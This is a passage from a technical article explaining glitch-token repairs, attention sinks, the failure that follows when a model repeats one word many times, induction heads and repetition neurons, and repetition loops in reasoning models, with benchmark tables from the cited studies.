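| rast + ruct + ure | 8 | 1 | 2 | 8/12 − 0.5 − 0.005 = 0.162 |

The model passes eleven of the twelve prompts with either split, but "ra + structure" scores much higher because it doesn't break any prompts. In this case, breaking one prompt cancels the gain from fixing six. Length hardly matters, since adding even eight tokens lowers the score by only 0.02.

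GlitchPatch takes the split with the highest utility, provided that utility is above 0.05, and tests it on four new prompts. If the model fails any of them, GlitchPatch keeps the original token and does not try the runner-up, because if it kept testing splits on the same four prompts, one would eventually pass by luck.

Choosing a split for each glitch token separately fixes far more of them than applying one rule to all. On Qwen3.8-27B, replacing every glitch token with the two pieces from its last merge fixed 41.86%, and replacing it with single characters or bytes fixed 51.29%, even with no limit on length. GlitchPatch, which chooses each split separately, fixed 87.50%. When Tang and colleagues restricted it to pieces from the token's own merge history, the rate fell to 73.82%, so much of the gain comes from pieces the tokenizer would not have used.

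### How the four repairs compare

Tang and colleagues ran all four repairs on the same ten models and the same glitch tokens. They counted a token as fixed if the model passed the repetition, spelling and length tests after the repair.

| Repair | Access needed | Mean fix rate | Normal tokens broken | Added running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | Activations during every run | 24.63% | 0.024% | About 9.2% |
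| GlitchEdit | Permission to change embeddings | 58.39% | 0.012% | None |
| GlitchCleaner | Weights for training, and a modified model at run time | 70.73% | 0.046% | About 1% |
| GlitchPatch | Control of the token IDs sent to the model | 85.10% | 0% | Under 0.1% |

GlitchPatch lowered the average glitch rate from 14.88% to 2.27%. Its fix rate ranged from 80.50% on Gemma-4-E4B to 91.04% on Llama-3.1-70B, and it ranked first among the four repairs on every model. The four repairs rank in the same order when only the repetition test is counted, so the ranking does not depend on the doubtful letter-counting test.

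The exact margins are less certain. Tang and colleagues developed both GlitchEdit and GlitchPatch, and the two methods from other teams did much worse in this comparison than in their original evaluations. GlitchProber fell from 50.06% to 24.63% and GlitchCleaner from 86.88% to 70.73%. Newer models and stricter tests could explain part of the drop. Fan and colleagues also appear to have tested GlitchCleaner on the same tokens and wording they trained it on, which would inflate their original figure. GlitchPatch chooses its splits using prompts that are worded differently from the final tests but cover the same three skills.

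Running times also depend on the implementation. Fan and colleagues measured GlitchProber at 11.8 tokens per second, against 66.3 for the unmodified model, a far bigger slowdown than 9.2%.

A better test is to try the repair on tasks it was not designed for. Tang and colleagues sampled 2,000 glitch tokens from each of five models, including tokens that no method had repaired, and used them in three kinds of request.

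| Task | Original model | GlitchCleaner | GlitchPatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question about a named thing | 43.7% | 58.4% | 69.3% |
| Copy a whole sentence exactly | 39.5% | 53.8% | 65.7% |
| Complete code that uses the string as a name | 52.6% | 61.3% | 68.3% |
| Average | 45.2% | 57.9% | 67.8% |

The gain is large, but the repaired models still got about a third of these requests wrong. Some of those errors may be unrelated to the token, since models also make mistakes with ordinary names and code.

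Most users would notice little change. On four standard benchmarks, 1.9% of the questions contained a glitch token, and GlitchPatch changed the input for 1.5%. Across the ten models, these changes affected 489 inputs, and five answers went from wrong to right and two from right to wrong. Glitch tokens were more common in programming problems (7.6%) than in school mathematics (0.6%), so the repair is probably most useful for coding tools and other software that handles unusual names.

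Tang and colleagues also found that glitch tokens can make models more likely to give unsafe replies, and that repairing the tokens reduces this risk.

### What GlitchPatch cannot repair

On Qwen3.8-27B, 1,473 glitch tokens (5% of the total) have no alternative split because they are single bytes or other short units that no combination of normal tokens can replace. For the rest, the fix rate rises with the number of alternative splits, from 85.4% for tokens with one to three to 98.7% for those with more than fifty.

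For another 5.6% of Qwen's glitch tokens, no split had enough utility. With the default settings, a split that fixes one prompt and breaks none has enough, because 1/12 minus the maximum length penalty is still 0.063. The rejected splits must therefore have either fixed no prompts or broken at least one that worked.

The formula also excludes tokens that fail all twelve prompts. For these tokens, *m*₊ is zero, so calculating the utility would require dividing by zero, and GlitchPatch keeps the original token. This affects only about 0.1% of Qwen's glitch tokens, or roughly 30, but they may include the most severely under-trained ones.

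Fine-tuning can change which tokens fail and which splits work, so the developer has to rebuild the replacement table for every new checkpoint (saved version of the model). For the models tested, building it took between 22 minutes and a little over two hours on eight A100 graphics chips, less time than preparing any of the other repairs.

GlitchPatch breaks 0% of normal tokens because its table contains only glitch tokens. A prompt with none of them reaches the model unchanged, so the figure would be 0% even if every replacement were bad. A more informative test used 1,500 questions about ordinary words next to a repaired token. The repair corrected six answers and spoiled seven, so it does not seem to disturb the surrounding text. The other three repairs broke fewer than one normal token in 2,000 on average, so GlitchPatch's advantage here is small.

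GlitchPatch changes the token IDs that the model receives but leaves the text and the model's weights unchanged. A user who can send only text therefore can't apply it, but the company running the model can.

The repair also changes only the model's input. It can help with copying, because a model that receives "ra" and "structure" can write the same two tokens back. But it does not stop a model from producing a token where it doesn't belong, as DeepSeek-V3.1 did when it put "极" into file paths.

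## Why models fail when one word is repeated many times

Models can also fail on ordinary words. A model asked to repeat one many times does so for a while and then writes unrelated text. When Yona and colleagues gave the open model Pythia-12b the word "as" 50 times, it went on to explain how 3D printing works. Nasr and colleagues first described the failure in 2023 and found that the unrelated text could include memorised training data.

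When a user asks a model to repeat one word many times, the model can't keep repeating it. This is almost the reverse of a model that starts repeating itself unprompted. Yona and colleagues trace the failure to attention sinks, which models normally rely on to write fluently.

### What attention sinks are for

An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives the attention a head does not need for other tokens. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2024) named the phenomenon in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, while trying to run models on very long conversations by keeping only the most recent tokens in the KV cache. The models broke down once the text outgrew the cache, and MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable* describes the resulting output as gibberish. Permanently keeping the first four tokens in the cache solved the problem, and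 the models then stayed stable for more than four million tokens.

The first token matters even if it carries no useful information. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) examined a head in Google's Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends to it. Otherwise it attends to the marker that opens the text, which acts as an attention sink. The marker's value vector is very small, so the head adds almost nothing to the hidden state.

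Attention mixes information between positions, and too much mixing over many layers makes the hidden states hard to tell apart. A head can limit this mixing by giving most of its attention to the first token, which then acts as an attention sink. When Barbero and colleagues changed a single word in a prompt to Gemma, such as "greatest" to "best", the other hidden states changed much more if they had removed the opening marker. Larger models seem to use sinks more. In Llama 3.1 8B, 46% of heads give the first token at least 80% of their attention on average, compared with 78% of heads in the 405B model.

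Barbero and colleagues also trained a small model with the marker always first, then tested it without the marker. Its loss, a measure of prediction error, rose from 2.69 to 7.56, which means the typical probability it gave the correct next token fell from about 7% to 0.05%.

### How the first token becomes a sink

Llama 2's embeddings contain no information about position, so its layers have to identify the first token another way. Yona and colleagues found that the layers do this in three steps.

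**The first attention layer marks the first token.** In this layer, a token's query and key are nearly at right angles, so its attention score for itself is low and it attends to other tokens instead. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so its attention weight on itself is 1. Its attention output therefore contains only its own value, while a later token's output is normally a mixture of several tokens' values. This difference marks the first token, and a single neuron in the first layer can separate first tokens from later ones perfectly.

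**A few neurons enlarge its hidden state.** In the second layer of Llama 2 7B, two "sink neurons" respond to the mark by adding very large numbers to the hidden state. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found the enlargement in the same layer and worked out why it is so strong. For the few affected numbers in the hidden state, the feed-forward part adds approximately

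*λ* (*s* · *h*)²

where *h* is the rescaled hidden state, *s* is the direction that triggers the enlargement and *λ* is a large constant. Because of the square, a match ten times as strong produces an output a hundred times as large.

**Later layers attend to the enlarged token.** Before each attention step, the model rescales the hidden state to a standard size. If a few numbers are far larger than the rest, rescaling leaves the rest close to zero. For example, (1000, 2, −3) and (1000, −4, 1) become nearly identical. The enlarged token therefore has almost the same key whatever the word is, and many heads have learned queries that match this key. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that sinks consistently appear in the layers after the enlargement.

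Almost any token can become a sink this way. Sun and colleagues put every token in the vocabulary in first position in seven Llama and Qwen models, and the models enlarged between 98.4% and 99.9% of them. The exceptions were mostly rare characters whose embeddings had barely changed from their starting values, so they were probably under-trained.

### Why repeated words get the same mark

The first layer marks a token whose attention output is a single unmixed value. Copies of a word all have the same value, because rotary position encoding does not rotate values. If that value is (4, 1) and a head spreads its attention over three copies with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the weighted sum is still (4, 1), the same as for one copy attending to itself.

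In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) proved that if the input is only one token repeated, every copy has the same hidden state at every layer, so the hidden state of every copy is enlarged. They then measured how many heads give the first token more than 30% of their attention on average.

| Model | Ordinary text | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 92% | 0% |
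| Llama 3 8B | 99% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 97% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 77% | 62% |

The copies still attract attention despite the zeros. They all look like first tokens to the model, so they share the attention that would normally go to one. GPT-2, by contrast, can distinguish the copies because it adds a learned position vector to each embedding. When Gu and colleagues swapped the vectors for the first and fifth positions, the sink moved to the fifth token.

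A real prompt also contains other text, such as the instruction to repeat the word. The first copies mix in values from this prefix, but its influence shrinks as the copies accumulate. Suppose there are 20 prefix tokens and a head gives each a score 2 higher than a copy's. Softmax then gives each prefix token e², or 7.39, times the weight of a copy. After *n* copies, the prefix's share of the attention is

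share = (20 × 7.39) / (20 × 7.39 + *n*)

The prefix holds about 23% of the attention after 500 repetitions and 3% after 5,000.

Yona and colleagues proved that if the prefix stays fixed and the number of repetitions, *n*, grows without limit, the hidden state of the last copy converges to what it would be if the word were the entire input. In the first layer, the difference shrinks at least as fast as 1/*n*. Each later layer can magnify the remaining difference only by a bounded factor, so it still approaches zero.

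With enough copies of the word, the model's next-token prediction should therefore approach the one it would make after seeing the word once, with no instruction. This would explain why the text that follows has so little to do with the request.

The theorem doesn't specify how many copies a real model needs, so Yona and colleagues measured this.

| Model | Repetitions needed to create a sink | Layer with the sink neurons | Sink neurons found |
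|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 450 | Third | 1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,000 | Second | 2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 1,200 | Second | 2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4,000 | Second | 2 |

Some words, including "Another" and "dust", did not create sinks in Llama 2. They may need more repetitions than the test used, or something else may prevent the sinks from forming.

### Testing the cause

Large hidden states and strong attention could occur together without one component causing both. Yona and colleagues therefore looked for the neurons that added most to the hidden state of the opening marker, and set their output to zero. They gave Llama 2 the six tokens of "Another one bites the dust", with 1,200 repetitions. With these sink neurons switched off, the hidden states of the opening marker and the repeated tokens were no longer abnormally large. The test gave the same result in Llama 1, Llama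 3 and Mistral.

This is strong evidence that the same neurons enlarge the hidden states of first tokens and repeated tokens. It is weaker evidence about what causes the unrelated text, because a hidden state can return to normal size without the model's reply improving. The theorem suggests that the prefix would lose its influence even without sink neurons.

Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, tested the marking step without repetition. They forced the 16th token of ordinary text to attend only to itself, as a first token does. They then counted the heads that gave this token more than 30% of their attention on average.

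| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.7% | 84% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.1% | 74% |
| Qwen2 7B | 0% | 51% |
| Pythia 1B | 0% | 47% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 4% | 15% |

Forcing this in only the first three layers produced at least 90% of the full effect, which fits with a mark made early in the network. Changing the rotation of the first token's key did not substantially weaken the sink in any of the five models.

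Kiya and colleagues also inserted one different word near the start of a 64-token run of copies. In Llama 3.2 3B, the copies before the inserted word had very large hidden states, but those after it did not. So a single different value is enough to prevent these large states in a short run, which helps explain why Yona and colleagues needed hundreds or thousands of copies to overcome a prefix. The pattern was also clear in Llama 2 and Qwen2, but weaker and less consistent in Mistral and Pythia.

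### Correcting the sink neurons

Blocking long runs of one word would not fully prevent the failure, because similar but non-identical tokens can have the same effect. Switching off the sink neurons completely is risky because it removes the normal sink on the first token.

Yona and colleagues' correction lets only the first token trigger a sink neuron. While the model reads the prompt, the correction records the neuron's activity at the second token, which is normally low, and copies that value to every later position, leaving the first token's value unchanged. It uses the same value for each token the model writes. The correction doesn't change the model's weights, but the developer needs access to the model's activations while it runs.

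The correction works only if the second token is ordinary. If a prompt had no opening marker and began with the repeated word, the second token could already have the mark, and the correction would copy the wrong number everywhere.

To check for side effects, Yona and colleagues ran five standard benchmarks before and after the correction. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points.

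| Benchmark | Llama 1 7B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | +0.12 | +0.97 | −0.83 |
| HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.48 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −1.83 | +0.24 | −1.11 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.48 |
| AI2-ARC (science questions) | +0.26 | −0.18 | −0.51 |

Yona and colleagues call these changes negligible. That seems fair for Llama 2, but Mistral's scores fell slightly on all five benchmarks, by 0.68 points on average. Sun and colleagues found that full stops and line breaks can also become sinks in ordinary text. The correction may suppress these sinks too, which could explain the drop. If so, the drop could be larger in long documents, which these benchmarks do not test.

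The correction's benefit is harder to judge than its drawbacks. Yona and colleagues give examples of improved replies, including Llama 1's replies to two repeated prompts, but don't report how often the correction prevents unrelated text.

### How far the explanation extends

Yona and colleagues' main tests used four models from 2023 and 2024, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. All four have sink neurons, but the first attention layer's preference for other tokens was specific to Llama 2. Kiya and colleagues' explanation, that an unmixed value creates the mark, applies to more models because it doesn't require this preference. Neither explanation accounts for every failure with repeated words. For example, *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) ruled out attention sinks as the reason small models miscount a list of ten items.

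Sun and colleagues found the same enlargement of first tokens in Qwen3, so at least part of the mechanism is present in newer models. But the enlargement depends on design choices that developers can change. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an extra rescaling step after each part of a layer, the largest number in its hidden states fell from 3,818 to 520, while the share of heads with a sink barely changed, from 46.0% to 44.7%. Such a model still has sinks, but a correction aimed at a few very active neurons might not work on it.

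Some newer models replace most of their attention layers with linear attention, a method that needs less computation because it summarises earlier text in a fixed amount of memory. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) found a weaker and less stable link between sinks and large hidden states in these hybrids.

The gpt-oss models have an extra term in the softmax denominator, which affects the theorem because the weights on real tokens can then sum to less than one. If a token's score equals this extra term, a single copy gets half the weight and the other half goes to no token. With 500 copies, the real tokens together get 500/501 of the weight. A long run of copies therefore produces a different attention output from a single token, so the first layer could in principle distinguish them. A direct test would be needed to show whether gpt-oss uses this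 difference and whether it avoids the failure as a result.

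## How repeated text makes more repetition likely

In an ordinary repetition loop, the model repeats text without being asked to, and each copy it writes makes another more likely. Researchers call this kind of failure text degeneration.

### When the most probable text is a loop

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of 5,000 web documents for up to 200 tokens. They counted a continuation as a loop if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. The table also gives the typical probability the model assigned to each token, which is one divided by the reported perplexity.

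| How the text was chosen | Typical token probability | Ended in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human writing | 8% | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 67% | 73.66% |
| Beam search | 68% | 28.94% |
| Random draws from the top 40 tokens, temperature 0.7 | 29% | 8.86% |
| Random draws, temperature 0.9 | 10% | 0.66% |
| Random draws, temperature 1 | 4% | 0.22% |

Beam search follows several continuations at once and keeps the most probable. When GPT-2 was run with beam search to continue a story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it kept repeating "Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México".

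Holtzman and colleagues found that language models give a phrase a higher probability each time it occurs, even if it consists of random tokens. People rarely write the most predictable word for long, and Holtzman and colleagues suggested that this is because people avoid stating the obvious. They doubted that larger models with the same training objective would solve the problem.

Greedy decoding exposes repetition but can't fully explain it, since it picks a repeated phrase only because the model already gives that phrase the highest probability.

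### Repetition in the training data

In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) looked for the source of this preference in the training text. They measured repetition as the share of neighbouring word pairs that repeat an earlier pair. "The cat saw the cat" has four pairs, and only the last, "the cat", repeats an earlier one, so its score is 25%.

Researchers sorted each of five text collections by how repetitive the text was, cut it into six parts with equal numbers of words, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text, and their output was more than ten times as repetitive as their training text. The parts may also have differed in subject and style, which could help explain the result. To avoid this problem, the researchers ran a second experiment on the full collections, randomly hiding repeated word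 sequences from the model's attention during training. This substantially reduced the loops, which is better evidence that learning from repetition causes them.

Larger models repeated themselves less, but the improvement shrank beyond 6.7 billion parameters, and a 66-billion-parameter model still had a high repetition score. Fine-tuning made a bigger difference for Llama 2 7B, though the effect depended on the data.

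| Fine-tuning data | Repeated pairs in the data | Repeated pairs in the output |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 47.8% |
| Alpaca, a set of requests and responses | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Alpaca plus examples made from Wikipedia | 9.7% | 41.6% |
| Examples made from Wikipedia only | 10.3% | 54.1% |

Here the output was three to five times as repetitive as the fine-tuning data, well short of tenfold. The datasets also differ in content, so the repetition score may not explain the whole effect. But the results show that instruction tuning alone doesn't prevent loops.

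Repetition is often useful in good writing. A biography has to repeat its subject's name, and a model predicts the name better if it learns to copy it from earlier in the text. Repetition loops are probably a side effect of learning to copy.

### How a model copies from earlier text

The best understood copying mechanism is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier copy of the current token and makes the token that followed it more likely. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) describes it as part of a two-head circuit, following earlier work by Olsson and colleagues.

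*Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses the example text "I love oranges. I love". We can treat each word and the full stop as one token. At each position, an attention head in an early layer first adds information about the previous token.

| Position | Token | Previous token | Does the previous token match "love"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I | none | No |
| 2 | love | I | No |
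| 3 | oranges | love | Yes |
| 4 | . | oranges | No |
| 5 | I | . | No |
| 6 | love | I | No |

The model must now predict the token after position 6. The induction head, in a later layer, compares the current token, "love", with the previous-token information at each position. Position 3 matches, so the head attends to it and raises the logit of "oranges". If the model writes "oranges", the same process promotes the full stop, then "I", then "love", and the sentence starts again.

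Each completed sentence adds another match. Suppose 100 unrelated tokens come before *n* copies of the sentence, followed by "I love". If the head scores each match 4 higher than any other token, softmax gives a match e⁴, or 54.6, times the weight of another token. The matches then receive

share = 54.6*n* / (54.6*n* + 3*n* + 102)

of the head's attention. The 3*n* counts the other three tokens in each copy, and the 102 counts the unrelated tokens and the final "I love". Suppose also that "oranges" starts with a probability of 5% and that the head adds five times this share to its logit.

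| Earlier copies | Attention on matches | Probability of "oranges" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 5% |
| 1 | 34% | 23% |
| 2 | 50% | 39% |
| 5 | 70% | 64% |
| 10 | 81% | 75% |
| 100 | 93% | 85% |

The numbers are invented, and a real model has many heads, but the example shows why the probability climbs quickly and then levels off. When "oranges" has a probability of 75%, random sampling still has a one-in-four chance of leaving the loop at this word, while greedy decoding always picks "oranges".

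A match with earlier text doesn't always lead to copying. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) found that induction heads in Llama 2 7B attended strongly to an earlier item in one context but not in a matched control. The rest of the text therefore affects whether these heads become active.

### How confidence grows with each copy

Xu and colleagues measured this growth in a 750-million-parameter model they had trained on Wikipedia articles. They took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 made of random tokens, and repeated each sentence up to 100 times in the model's input. After one copy, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable than they had been the first time. The average probability kept rising with further copies until it leveled off.

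The probability of repetition rose faster and higher for sentences that were probable to begin with. This makes greedy decoding especially prone to loops, since it produces probable sentences. In one case, the model wrote "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands" and then repeated it over and over. Human writers almost never do this. Only 0.02% of the sentences in the Wikipedia data repeat the one before.

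Some parts of a model limit how much its confidence grows when text repeats. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) tested GPT-2 Small on 100 sequences that each occurred twice, and the entropy of the model's predictions fell during the second occurrence. One neuron in the last layer limited this fall. When the researchers held that neuron at its average activation from the first occurrence, entropy dropped by up to a further 70%.

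How the model reaches high confidence also depends on how the repetition began. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave Pythia 1.4B the first 50 characters of 16,000 sentences and used greedy decoding. About 82% of the continuations fell into loops. They then gave the model two copies of the looping text, without the original opening, so that the model would produce the same loop by copying.

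The model ended up giving the repeated text a very high probability in both cases. After the natural openings, the probability was high from the start. With the pasted copies, it started low and jumped after the second copy. Part of this difference comes from the set-up, because the natural openings were chosen for leading straight into a loop, while the pasted text had lost the context that made it likely.

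These results don't explain why the model writes the first copy. Mahaut and Franzon discuss earlier work suggesting that models fall back on repetition when they are uncertain, for example when they lack a fact they need. A repeated phrase is then an easy continuation, and the model's growing confidence in it keeps the repetition going.

### Repetition neurons

Attention heads are not the only components that respond to repeated text. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked in the feed-forward layers of three English models and one Japanese model. They collected 1,000 texts from each model in which the same ten tokens occurred three times at equal intervals. For each neuron, they calculated

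Δ = average activation after the repetition began − average activation before it

over 30 tokens on each side, where the repetition begins at the start of the second copy. A neuron that averages 0.1 before this point and 0.9 after it has a Δ of 0.8. The neurons with the highest Δ are the repetition neurons.

Only a small number of neurons stood out. Most were in the last layer, with a smaller peak in the middle layers, and in Gemma 2B the strongest ones became more active as the repetition went on. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that the neurons in the middle layers detect the repeated pattern and those in the last layer make the model copy it.

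Hiraoka and Inui tested this by setting the neurons to zero at the point where each of 100 new texts began to repeat. The number of texts with loops fell by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings. Switching off random neurons had less effect. They attribute roughly 30% of the problem to these neurons and leave the rest unexplained.

Activating the neurons caused loops in text that had none. In one example, the researchers activated them while Gemma 2B was writing about kitchen sink drains. The model finished its sentence normally, then began copying sentences from before the intervention. This suggests that the neurons promote copying in general, not just repetition of the last word. However, activating random neurons also produced many loops, so almost any disturbance to a model can make it repeat itself.

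Repetition is also linked to patterns of activity across many neurons, which researchers call features. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) increased repetition by activating these features. The effect was strongest in GPT-2 Small and weaker in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

### What else these components do

In-context learning, a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt, also requires recognising repeated patterns. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) tested whether this ability depends on the same components. They gave Llama 3.1 8B ten labelled sequences, some with a pattern and some random, and asked it to label another. The labels were "Foo" and "Bar", so the model had to work out their meaning from the examples.

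They then switched off either 250 repetition neurons in one part of the network or 31 induction heads, about 3% of all heads. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often the model correctly labelled sequences that had the pattern.

| Pattern | Early neurons | Middle neurons | Late neurons | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XHXH | −0.7 | −3.8 | −43.4 | −76.7 |
| VDDD | −0.6 | −2.2 | −55.9 | −77.1 |
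| XBVBX | +0.5 | −7.0 | −68.0 | −75.4 |
| Fruit, then animal | −1.0 | −1.5 | −38.0 | −53.1 |
| Vegetable, then vehicle | −1.7 | −5.2 | −59.3 | −63.2 |

These drops make the damage look larger than it was, because they came partly from the model becoming more inclined to answer "no pattern" with the induction heads off. Its accuracy on random sequences rose by 3 to 38 points. For XBVBX, average accuracy over both kinds of sequence fell by about 19 points, compared with 75 for the patterned sequences alone.

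Switching off the late neurons reduced loops in ordinary text by up to 40%, but it also damaged translation. Without examples in the prompt, the model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100, fell by 12 points for Czech, 7 for German and 6 for Chinese. Switching off the middle neurons also reduced loops but changed these scores by less than one point. The late neurons must therefore have useful functions besides repetition, which makes them a poor target for repair.

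Doan and colleagues propose that induction heads detect a pattern and then activate the repetition neurons, which enforce it. Switching off both groups lowered accuracy at labelling patterned sequences by more than 90 points in three of the five tasks. They take the result as support for that order, but it fits better with the two groups working partly in parallel. If the neurons acted only on a signal from these heads, switching off both groups would do no more harm than switching off the heads alone.

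### Do induction heads take over in a loop?

*Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that induction heads come to dominate the output during a loop, leaving the other heads little influence. The paper has been withdrawn, but *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, a survey by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), still cites it as evidence.

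To measure a head's influence, Wang and colleagues ran a model on text that it could continue by copying, then on an altered version without the token to copy. They inserted one head's output from the intact run into the altered run and measured how much of the lost logit came back. If the correct token's logit is 8 in the intact run and 2 in the altered one, a head that raises it to 5 has an influence of 0.5. They classed the most influential 2% of heads as induction heads and calculated

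*τ* = total influence of the induction heads / total influence of all heads

In Qwen2.5 7B, *τ* rose sharply while the model repeated a token and stayed fairly low on exam questions. This is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers chose these heads for their influence on copying, so we would expect them to have a large share of the influence when the model copies. The total also leaves out the feed-forward layers, so *τ* can't show whether induction heads matter more than repetition neurons.

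The mathematical argument is also flawed. Its conclusion is that when *τ* is at least 0.65 and the model is repeating a single token, entropy falls at every step by at least 65% of its maximum possible value. Two such drops in a row would make entropy negative, which is impossible.

Other results count against a takeover by induction heads. Hiraoka and Inui compared which layers contain induction heads and which contain repetition neurons. In Gemma 2B, both had two peaks in similar places, but induction heads were most common in layer 14 of 18 and repetition neurons in layer 18. In Pythia 2.8B and Llama 3.2 3B, their positions did not align strongly. Components in different layers can still work together, so this mismatch alone doesn't rule out a connection.

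Doan and colleagues found that switching off the top 3% of induction heads sharply reduced loops, but switching off more brought some of the repetition back. Switching off random heads also reduced loops somewhat. If induction heads alone sustained the loops, switching off more of them should not have increased repetition.

Mahaut and Franzon found that identical loops can involve different attention heads. When Pythia 1.4B copied text that had been pasted in, a few heads strongly favoured the next token of the loop and some favoured leaving it. After natural openings, most heads slightly favoured the loop. Two heads were active in both cases, but after natural openings they reached full strength only once the text contained two copies of the repeated passage.

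This timing suggests that a loop can begin for other reasons and then trigger the copying mechanism. The evidence is indirect because the method estimates which token each head promotes but doesn't test what happens without that head. The smallest model, with 70 million parameters, relied on the same two heads in both cases, so the separation may appear only in larger models.

Induction heads therefore help to sustain many loops, but the evidence does not support treating them as the single cause.

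### Is there also a loop inside the model?

In a standard model, the signal passes through each layer only once per step, so the model can't run a recursive process within a single step, though output that keeps returning to the same words may suggest one.

The KV cache doesn't change this. When the model processes a new token, attention in layer 20 can read the keys and values that layer 20 computed for earlier tokens, which depend only on the layers below. Information can therefore move forward to later tokens and up to higher layers, but not down to lower ones.

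The chosen token is the only result that returns to the first layer. In gpt-oss-120b, it is one of 201,088 possible tokens, so it carries at most about 17.6 bits of information, far less than a hidden state of 2,880 numbers can hold. A 100-token reply can still involve 3,600 layers in sequence, 36 for each token, but only by going through a written token after each pass.

A model can use this route to continue a calculation over many tokens, and in that sense the model and text together can be recursive. But the cache is not an independent source of repetition, because software could delete it, recompute it from the same text and get the same values, apart from rounding differences and serving faults.

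The experiment by Xu and colleagues supports this account. They gave the model repeated sentences it had not written, and the probability it assigned to the next copy still rose. Repeated text alone was therefore enough to start the effect.

Some experimental models do have an internal loop. One kind runs the same block of layers several times before choosing a token. Another feeds the final hidden state back into the first layer as the next input, without turning it into a token. Such a model could in principle get stuck before any repetition appears in the text, for instance if its hidden state kept alternating between two values. The copying experiments above used standard models, so they don't show whether this happens in practice.

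Diffusion language models are a different exception. They fill in many positions over repeated passes through the network. *Context Tokens are Anchors* studied versions that also process images and found that caching intermediate results to save time often made them repeat themselves. Cached results stay valid in a standard model because earlier tokens don't change, but in a diffusion model they can become out of date when the surrounding text changes between passes.

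## Why reasoning models get stuck in loops

Once a passage has repeated a few times, a model becomes more likely to repeat it again. Reasoning models have many opportunities to produce the first copies because they write thousands of tokens before answering and learned from examples full of rechecking, restating and starting over. After writing "Wait, let me check that again", a model may find an error, or it may write the same paragraph again.

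### How often it happens

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open reasoning models on the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a US high-school mathematics contest. Each model generated 20 responses to each problem at each of six temperatures, with a limit of 30,000 tokens per response. A response counted as a loop if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times.

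This definition is strict. When the researchers loosened it to 10 tokens appearing 10 times, the measured loop rate for one model rose from 30% to 84%. Nearly all the extra cases they inspected were false alarms, such as a formula repeated for good reason.

Most of the models had learned to reason by distillation, in which a "student" model trains on text written by a "teacher" model, which is usually larger. The table gives the results for greedy decoding.

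| Model | Teacher | Responses with a loop |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | DeepSeek-R1 | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | DeepSeek-R1 | 54% |
| OpenThinker3 1.5B | QwQ-32B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 7B | QwQ-32B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | OpenAI's o3-mini | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | o3-mini, then reinforcement learning | 45% |

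The smaller OpenThinker3 loops more than seven times as often as its teacher, QwQ-32B. A perfect copy would loop only as often as QwQ-32B, so OpenThinker3 must have learned its teacher's behaviour imperfectly. Looping is also more common on harder problems. OpenThinker3 1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the 20 hardest problems and 13% of its responses to the 20 easiest.

Unlike the other models, the Phi-4 models looped more on easy problems than on hard ones. They often found the answer and then got stuck announcing it, repeating sentences like "We'll produce answer in plain text." They reached that point more often on easy problems, so a loop doesn't always mean that the problem was hard for the model.

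### When the useful step is hard to learn

Pipis and colleagues propose two ways that learning errors can cause loops. The first starts with a choice between a useful step and a circular one. Suppose that at one point in a proof, the teacher takes the right next step 70% of the time and restates a known fact the other 30%. Restating is easy to learn because the fact is already in the text. The right step varies from problem to problem, and the student may not learn which of several steps the current problem needs.

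Let *p* be the teacher's probability of taking the easy step, and let *n* be the number of hard steps that the student can't tell apart, each of which is right equally often. Training minimises the average loss

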